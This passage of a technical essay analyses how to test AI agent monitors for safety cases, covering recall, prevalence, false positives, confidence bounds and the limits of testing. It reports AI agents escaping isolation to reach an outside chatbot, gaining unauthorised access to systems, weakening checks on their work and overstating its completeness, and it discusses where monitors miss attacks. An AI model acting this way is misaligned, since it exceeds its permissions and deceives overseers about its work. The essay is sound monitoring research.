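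The objection justifies distrusting any single estimate of prevalence, but not leaving prevalence out, because a safety case without it puts no limit on the number of misses. There are several ways to make a claim that doesn't rest on one estimate.

The company can make its claim conditional on an attempt, such as "if an agent tries to steal credentials, the system stops it at least 95% of the time." Such a claim doesn't depend on prevalence, and the company can test it. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in July 2026, after using new safeguards to replay a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of these actions and that all the misses were of low severity. In one miss, the model logged into other running machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees,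 without a good reason. Another evaluator might not call that low severity, so a conditional claim should define its severity levels in advance. Conditional claims also don't estimate how many attempts to expect, and an adversary who chooses the number of attempts can also choose the kind that the monitor catches least often.

A worst-case bound assumes the largest possible number of attempts. If every trajectory could be harmful, a monitor with 90% recall could miss 100,000 a day, and no realistic monitor could meet a useful limit. The bound becomes useful when something outside the monitor restricts the number of attempts. If only 10 trajectories in the 90 days have access to a critical password, at most 10 can be harmful, and a recall of 99.5% keeps the chance of missing any of them at or below 5%.

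Stopping the agents can also provide such a bound. Suppose attempts come one at a time and the company halts every agent as soon as it catches one. With 90% recall, the chance that any attempt succeeds before the halt is at most 10%, no matter how many attempts the agents would have made. This is because an attempt can succeed before the first catch only if the monitor misses the first one. If the company waited for three catches, the chance could be as high as 27% if the monitor's errors were independent.

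This is a strong result for such a simple rule, but it doesn't hold if attempts happen at the same time. With 20 simultaneous attempts and independent errors, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The rule also requires a halt that takes effect before the next attempt. It would be impractical for everyday harms, because in the running example it would stop all work nearly every day.

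When a company has some evidence about prevalence, a range reflects its uncertainty better than a single estimate. If between 1 and 100 trajectories in a million are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall would miss between 9 and 900 harmful trajectories in 90 days. The safety case should meet its limit at the upper end of the range. It should also explain how the company arrived at that upper end, because otherwise the company could choose a range that gave the answer it wanted.

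Finally, the safety case can expire when its assumptions stop holding. A case written for 90 million trajectories might lapse when the company reaches that number, even if that takes only 60 days. The company can count trajectories exactly, so this limit doesn't depend on the monitor. The company can also set a limit on confirmed harm. In the running example, reviewers who recognised every true alert would confirm about 9 cases a day. More than 20 in one day would almost never happen by chance if cases were independent, so a count above 20 could trigger a review. But a rise in a kind of harm the monitor can't detect wouldn't trigger one.

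Every safety case that relies on a monitor should state the probability that the monitor misses a harmful action when one is attempted, because this is the only failure probability developers can test directly. For common harms, it is probably enough to add a range for how often they will be attempted, with a limit that triggers review. Potential catastrophes call for restricted access and a rule for stopping the agents, because any estimate of how often an agent will attempt one is likely to be little more than a guess.

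### What current proposals specify

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases for its own work. In September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability.

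In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections the company uses during research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate during research and internal use. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

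An incident in the same news report shows how little of the response time those 35 seconds cover. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A limit on response time should therefore run from the harmful action until the agent can do no more damage. If it starts with the order to stop, it leaves out the time people take to notice and decide.

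OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed human abilities by more than an agreed amount. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass, both of which it would need to become a requirement.

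The block rate that Apollo Research published for Watcher is per action, and METR's 5% is per trajectory. OpenAI's figures concern coverage and response time. Each is useful, but even together they do not determine the chance that serious harm gets through in a given period, which also depends on recall, volume and prevalence.

### A specimen requirement

The following requirement uses invented numbers for a smaller deployment than the running example. It covers one severe harm, and the company would need separate requirements for other harms.

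| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Harm | An agent sends credentials outside the company without permission |
| Limit | At most a 5% chance that any such transfer succeeds |
| Period | 90 days |
| Volume | At most 10,000 trajectories a day with access to credentials, or 900,000 in total |
| Assumed prevalence | At most 1 attempt per million of these trajectories |
| Coverage | The monitor sees at least 99% of attempts |
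| Recall | The whole system stops at least 95% of all attempts, including those the monitor never sees |
| Response time | The monitor holds a flagged transfer before it runs, and a reviewer decides within one hour |
| Alert limit | At most 20 false alerts a day |
| Confidence | 99% that the true recall is at least 95% |
| Review | One confirmed attempt, or a volume above the limit, suspends access to credentials until the company has found the cause |

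At the assumed prevalence, the company should expect 0.9 attempts in 90 days. Stopping 95% of them leaves 0.045 expected successful attempts, or a 4.4% chance of at least one. An attempt counts as stopped only if the credentials never leave the company, so a transfer that a reviewer wrongly approves counts as a successful attempt.

The level of confidence is higher than the customary 95% because uncertainty about recall uses up part of the 5% limit. Suppose there were a 5% chance that the tests had misled the company and the system stopped nothing at all. The chance of a successful theft would then be 59% in that case and 4.4% otherwise, for an average of 7.1%, which is over the limit. Reducing the chance of such an error to 1% brings the average down to just under 5%. (This treats confidence as the probability that the claim is true, which is a simplification.)

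The alert limit corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. Reading twenty alerts at 12 minutes each takes only four hours, but someone has to be on duty day and night to answer within an hour, so the response time determines the staffing. Over the whole period, reviewers would see about 1,800 false alerts and probably no more than one or two real ones. The alert limit would also have to leave them time for test cases.

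The 95% recall is the hardest requirement to meet, because it includes reviewers' mistakes. A company whose monitoring stopped only 60% of attempts, like the earlier cascade, could meet the same 5% limit if it gave no more than about 1,400 trajectories a day access to credentials. This figure does not allow for uncertainty about recall.

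## Testing whether a monitor meets its requirement

A company can count its trajectories exactly, but it has to estimate prevalence, the false-positive rate and recall from samples. The false-positive rate is by far the easiest of the three to measure because it depends only on benign trajectories, which are much more common than harmful ones.

### Confidence bounds and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 trajectories chosen at random and find no harm. Their best estimate of prevalence is zero, but the sample could easily have missed rare harm. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n independent trajectories are all benign is (1 − p)^n. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would be entirely benign about 5% of the time, and less often at any higher prevalence. This makes 0.3% the upper 95% confidence bound on prevalence.

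The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After zero events in n cases, the upper 95% bound is about 3 / n. (For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6 / n.) If reviewers do find harmful cases, the bound is higher:

| Harmful cases found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% bound | 3.0 / n | 4.7 / n | 6.3 / n | 10.5 / n | 17.0 / n |

To show that prevalence is below 10 in a million, the company in the running example would need to read 300,000 trajectories and find no harm in any of them. Five reviewers reading 40 a day each would take 1,500 days. If prevalence were 10 in a million, they would also have only a 5% chance of finding no harm.

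The example requirement assumes at most one attempted theft per million trajectories with access to credentials. To show this by sampling, the company would need 3 million trajectories, more than three times as many as its 90-day deployment contains. It would have to support the assumption in some other way, such as with records from earlier use of the same agents.

The rule also assumes that cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every harmful one. If 10,000 trajectories come from only 50 users, and one user's tasks tend to go wrong together, the sample may give little more information than 50 independent cases.

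The number of alerts is a poor substitute for the number of harmful cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's earlier monitoring system raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of trajectories. For 10 million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 such alerts per million. But severe harm could be more common than that if the monitor missed most of it.

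### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, researchers often use a language model as a judge. The judge has its own recall and false-positive rate, so the share of cases it flags differs from the true prevalence:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

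prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The judge's errors matter more as the true rate falls. The table shows what a judge with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Share flagged ÷ true prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 1.8 |
| 10 in a million | 0.1008% | 101 |

The uncorrected figure is slightly too low at a prevalence of 2%, because the judge misses some cases. At 10 in a million, it is about 100 times too high, because nearly everything the judge flags is benign.

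The correction would recover the true figure in the last row only if the company knew the judge's false-positive rate almost exactly. The formula would give a prevalence of 135 in a million if the company believed the rate was 0.09%, and a negative number if it believed the rate was 0.11%. Measuring the rate precisely enough to be useful would take about 240 million correctly labeled benign trajectories.

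For rare harms, it is better to have people check everything the judge flags. In a million trajectories, this judge would flag about 1,008, of which 8 would be harmful, and five reviewers could check them all in about five days. Dividing the 8 confirmed cases by the judge's recall of 80% gives the correct total of 10. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's false-positive rate, but it does require knowing its recall, and it depends on reviewers recognising harm.

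### Transluce's study of coding agents

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used two language-model judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. One judge looked for monitor evasion (weakening a check on the agent's work without permission) and the other for overselling (overstating how complete or well tested the work was). A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

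To build each judge, the researchers gave Claude Fable a description of the behaviour and some annotated transcripts. The model wrote a detailed rubric, which the researchers revised by hand. They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe and rewrote the rubric. They also compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case against each severe finding and then decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

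| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These checks mainly guard against false positives, which the researchers particularly wanted to avoid. A sceptic that examines only severe findings can't find a severe case that the judge missed. The 100 random sessions were also too few to measure recall, since they would contain only about two severe cases at a rate of 2%. If the judge's recall was 50%, the true rate of monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be nearly 4%.

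The 0.0% figure for Transluce's own sessions means that the judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion among 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate on such sessions is unlikely to exceed about 0.13%. If the same rate held for SWE-chat, false positives would account for at most about a fifteenth of the 1.9%. But the rate could be higher if SWE-chat sessions contain more rules that an agent might appear to break.

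Even for Transluce's own sessions, the result does not rule out rare harm. If the judge found no cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound on prevalence of 0.08%, about 80 times the prevalence in the running example.

The SWE-chat figure is also less certain than you would expect from the number of sessions. If sessions were independent, the margin of error for monitor evasion would be about 0.4 percentage points. But one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review. Severe cases from everyone else made up about 1% of sessions. Agents can evade a review only if someone has asked for one, so prevalence depends on how people set up the work as well as on the model. A company that used the 1.9% figure in its own safety case could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

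### Measuring false positives on ordinary traffic

When harm is rare, a company can estimate its monitor's false-positive rate from the flag rate on ordinary traffic, without labelling any of it. In the running example, the flag rate is 1.0009% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The estimate is cautious because the flag rate is higher than the false-positive rate as long as the monitor flags a larger share of harmful cases than of benign ones.

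The approximation fails when harm is common. At a prevalence of 1.9%, the same monitor would flag 2.7% of trajectories, and reviewers would have to label a sample of the flags to separate false alarms from correct flags.

One day of traffic is usually enough to estimate a monitor's false-positive rate precisely. A monitor exactly at the company's limit of 1.9 false positives per 10,000 benign trajectories would raise about 190 false alerts in a million trajectories, with a margin of error of about 27 if the trajectories were independent. A small test set is much less informative. A monitor that flagged none of 500 benign trajectories could still have a false-positive rate of 0.6%, about 30 times the limit.

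However, an average measured on one day applies only to a similar mix of work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier generation of the system that stops Claude from helping with weapons. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic. A separate version for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

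The rates were much higher for some harmless chemistry questions. The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of one set and 26% of a harder set. Advanced chemistry probably looks more like the material the classifiers are supposed to block. A chemist could therefore find the system almost unusable even though most people would rarely notice the classifiers.

A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the average false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 26% on difficult tasks, which make up 1% of a company's tasks, and 0.38% on the rest. The overall rate is 0.64%, and the difficult tasks cause about two-fifths of the false alarms. If difficult tasks grow to 5% of the total, the overall rate rises to 1.7%, although neither the monitor nor its threshold has changed.

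Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by choosing thresholds that met several limits at once. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. On single WildChat messages, the rate could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, the increase could be at most 5 percentage points. A requirement for an agent monitor could similarly set one limit for routine coding, another for security testing, and an overall limit that fits the review budget.

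### How many harmful cases a recall test needs

The rule of three also applies to misses. If a monitor catches all of n representative harmful cases, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is about 3 / n. The table gives the number of cases a monitor must catch, without a miss, to demonstrate a given recall.

| Required recall | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
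| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.9943% | About 53,000 | About 81,000 |

The last row is the recall the company in the running example would need if its monitor were the only protection. This means a miss rate of 5.7 in 100,000. If the monitor missed one case in the test, the company would need about 83,000 cases instead of 53,000 for 95% confidence.

A monitor that only just meets the requirement will usually fail such a test. A monitor whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 53,000 cases without a miss. To have a 95% chance, a monitor would need a true miss rate of about 1 in a million.

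Tests of moderate recall are much more practical. The specimen requirement asks for 99% confidence that the whole system stops at least 95% of attempts. A test of 90 attacks can show this if the system stops all of them, but a system that stops 99% of attempts on average would pass only 40% of the time. A test of 260 attacks that allows up to five failures would give equally strong evidence, and the same system would pass it about 95% of the time. The company should choose the number of attacks and permitted failures before the test. Otherwise, it could keep adding attacks until the result looked good.

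By this standard, Anthropic's 91% recall on 187 synthetic trajectories is reasonably precise. It supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 87% on attacks like the ones Anthropic used.

### Synthetic attacks

A monitor's recall on test attacks is a good guide to its recall on real harmful actions only if the attacks closely resemble those actions. Developers can produce many synthetic attacks and know the correct label for each, but they can only write attacks they think of.

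A large number of test attacks can be misleading if they are variations on a few ideas. Suppose a developer writes 53 scenarios and has a language model produce 1,000 versions of each. If the monitor either catches every version of a scenario or misses them all, the 53,000 attacks count as only 53 independent cases. Catching all of them would show a miss rate below about 5.7%, not 5.7 in 100,000.

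Adding more attacks to a test set doesn't make up for leaving out a category of harm. If 1% of real harm is of a kind that the test set omits and the monitor can't detect, the monitor's recall on real harm can't exceed 99%, even if it gets a perfect score on the test. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported a perfect score for its monitor on a test of sabotaged code changes. For the same reason, that score is evidence about that kind of sabotage but provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

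A monitor's miss rate can be much higher on real cases than on synthetic ones. The monitor in Claude Code missed 17% of real cases of overstepping, about three times the 5.7% it missed among synthetic cases of data theft. With only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but even 9% is above the synthetic rate. The two sets also contain different kinds of harm, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to synthetic cases being easier.

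Developers can make synthetic attacks more representative by starting from real transcripts, inserting harmful steps into ordinary work, and matching the length and tools of real tasks. They can also ask outsiders to write some of the attacks. In March 2026, METR announced that a staff member had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The exercise produced, among other things, a set of agent trajectories containing covert attacks. Outsiders' attacks are more likely to expose weaknesses that the monitor's designers missed, especially if the developer doesn't use those attacks to improve the monitor.

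### Recorded incidents

Recorded incidents have the advantage of being real. A developer can replay them and count how many the current monitor flags, but there are usually too few to support a strong claim. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. If a monitor flagged all six, that would show only that its recall was above about 61%.

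In another example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

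Finding four out of four incidents shows with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 47%. Even that bound is generous, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the scan. The result is reassuring mainly because the original failure was due to limited coverage, and the second search covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts.

A more serious problem is the bias towards incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose 20% of harmful trajectories are obvious, employees report only those, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and half of the rest. The monitor's recall would be 100% on the reported incidents but 60% on all harmful trajectories. Collecting more incidents in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

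Incidents that an earlier version of the monitor discovered have a similar bias, since its successor will probably find them too. Incidents that were discovered through their consequences, such as a complaint from another company, are better evidence. Replaying old incidents is still a good way to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

### Random checks of unflagged traffic

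Examining a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor cleared is the only way to look for misses without first deciding what they look like. In the running example, the monitor clears about 990,000 trajectories a day, and one of them is harmful. Reviewers who checked a random 5% would examine about 50,000 trajectories a day and come across a missed case about once every 20 days, or once per million trajectories examined.

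The company's five reviewers can read 200 trajectories a day. If they did nothing else, they would find a missed case about once every 14 years. An AI judge could read 50,000 a day, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 50 false findings a day for people to check. The judge might also miss the same harmful trajectories as the monitor.

Random checks are much better at exposing common failures than rare ones. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged trajectories and find nothing wrong, missed harm probably affects less than 0.3% of that traffic. That limit would be informative for the everyday misconduct that Transluce measured. For severe harm in the running example, it would mean only that the monitor probably misses fewer than about 3,000 cases a day.

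Stratified sampling is a partial remedy. The company divides the unflagged traffic into groups, or strata, and checks a larger share of the groups where it expects misses. In the bell-curve example, most missed trajectories score just below the threshold. The table shows one way to distribute 50,000 daily checks.

| Unflagged trajectories, by score | Number a day | Missed harm a day | Checks a day | Misses found a day |
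|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 0.40 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| Next highest | 80,000 | 0.50 | 35,000 | 0.22 |
| Remainder | 900,000 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.0006 |

With the same number of checks, the company now finds a missed case about every 1.6 days instead of every 20 days. To estimate the total number of missed cases, it divides the number it found in each group by the share of that group it checked. Each missed case found in the middle group therefore counts as about 2.3, and each one found in the remainder counts as 180.

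Because of that last weight, the remedy is only partial. After 30 days, the company would have checked 150,000 trajectories from the remainder. If it found no harm, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be 18 misses a day in that group, twice as many as the monitor catches. Harm that the monitor doesn't recognise at all would receive low scores and end up in that group.

It therefore helps to divide traffic by how much damage an agent could do, rather than by the monitor's score. That depends partly on whether the agent has access to credentials, permission to change other monitors or connections to outside systems. If only 1,000 trajectories a day could cause a particular catastrophe, reviewers could read a fifth of them by reading nothing else that day, and a judge could read them all.

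### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

GovAI assessed the public evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, when it knew of no other company that had published information about offline monitoring. It judged the evidence insufficient. Anthropic's figures for flagged synthetic attacks didn't settle how many reached a person, because later filters can discard a transcript that the monitor has flagged. OpenAI's figures covered only cases that employees had noticed themselves. GovAI recommended that companies:

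1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of end-to-end recall if harm is as common in unmonitored work as in monitored work. The recommendations suit that purpose, but they don't include the false-positive rate or the number of attacks in each test. Without the number of attacks, a reader can't tell whether a reported recall of 100% comes from 10 attacks or 10,000.

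OpenAI has since allowed outsiders to examine its coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and interviewed roughly a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page internal report before publishing their account.

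The evaluators also found that 99.2% of traffic from internal agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a fault left about 10% of this eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July, so actual coverage in those months was about 89%. OpenAI fixed the fault during the exercise. When the exercise began, the monitor also didn't cover reinforcement learning training runs. Companies should therefore report coverage as the share of traffic their monitor actually processed, because the share eligible for monitoring can be higher.

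In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on varied real traffic. By October, it had broadened its tests to combine simulated attacks, audits of real traffic and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. This combination is sensible because audits can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to simulate, and simulated attacks can cover harms too rare for an audit to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, discusses whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use, including the problem that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

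Anthropic's main addition is the September account of its transcript searches. It gives the number of transcripts at each stage and reports that the first search missed a relevant set, both details that outsiders need. But it covers only searches of past records for one kind of incident, so it can't replace figures for how many synthetic attacks pass through the regular monitoring system and how many of those attacks the reviewers escalate.

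Outside evaluators may eventually supply such figures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), published the same month, proposes six claims for such assessors to test. One is that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally, and another is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which an AI system runs inside the company outside its control. These claims correspond to coverage and recall. To decide whether a monitor passes, an assessor would need a minimum for each, since "would detect" could mean 60% of the time or 99.99%.

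### The limits of testing

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing long before AI monitors existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software such as flight control, where the permitted failure rate can be as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough to make it practical.

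Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a Bayesian argument. A system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing, if there was little reason beforehand to expect any particular failure rate. By the same argument, a monitor that has caught 900 harmful trajectories in a row would have about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 900.

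The company in the running example wants a 95% chance of catching all 900 harmful trajectories it expects in 90 days. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, the monitor would need to catch about 17,000 test cases in a row. This is fewer than the 53,000 calculated earlier because it gives a 95% chance of no misses when averaged over the possible miss rates, while the earlier figure gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is low enough to provide such a chance. The company couldn't practically collect either number of real cases. At 10 harmful trajectories a day, 17,000 would take almost five years to occur and 53,000 more than 14, even if the company could identify every one, and it would replace both the agents and the monitor many times during either period.

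One reply is that a company usually knows something about a monitor before testing it. It may have tested an earlier version on similar attacks, or it may know something about how the monitor works. Suppose a fixed rule holds every outgoing message that contains a password from a known list. Engineers can prove from the rule's code that it does so for every possible message, which no number of test messages could establish. The proof wouldn't cover passwords that are missing from the list or disguised in the message, so engineers would still need tests to estimate how common those are.

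Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prior evidence can contribute, but pointed out that a modest test can support an extreme claim only if the prior evidence was already very strong. Such confidence is hard to justify for a language model, because a small change in its instructions or in the agents it monitors can change its errors. Results from an earlier version should therefore count for less than new ones, and the company should run both versions on the same attacks to check that they behave alike.

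Independent safeguards can also lower the recall a monitor needs. If a sandbox contained 99% of the harm the monitor missed, the required recall would fall from 99.994% to 99.4%. The company could demonstrate that recall with about 530 harmful cases, and the sandbox's 99% containment with about 300 attempts to get past it. The two tests would need about 830 cases in total, instead of the 53,000 needed to demonstrate 99.994% recall.

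Butler and Finelli objected to a form of this argument in which some engineers hoped to achieve very high reliability by running several separately written versions of a program, assuming that they would fail independently. That assumption also needs evidence. Showing directly that a monitor and a sandbox fail together on fewer than 5.7 in 100,000 attempts would take the 53,000 cases that the company was trying to avoid.

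The case for independence therefore has to rest mainly on the design of the safeguards. It is weak for two language models that read the same transcript, since they often make the same mistakes. It is stronger for a monitor paired with a sandbox that has no outside network connection, because the sandbox doesn't rely on interpreting the agent's intentions, which the monitor might misread. A joint test of a few hundred attacks can reveal a serious shared weakness, such as an administrator's account that lets an agent switch off both safeguards, but it can't prove that they are independent.
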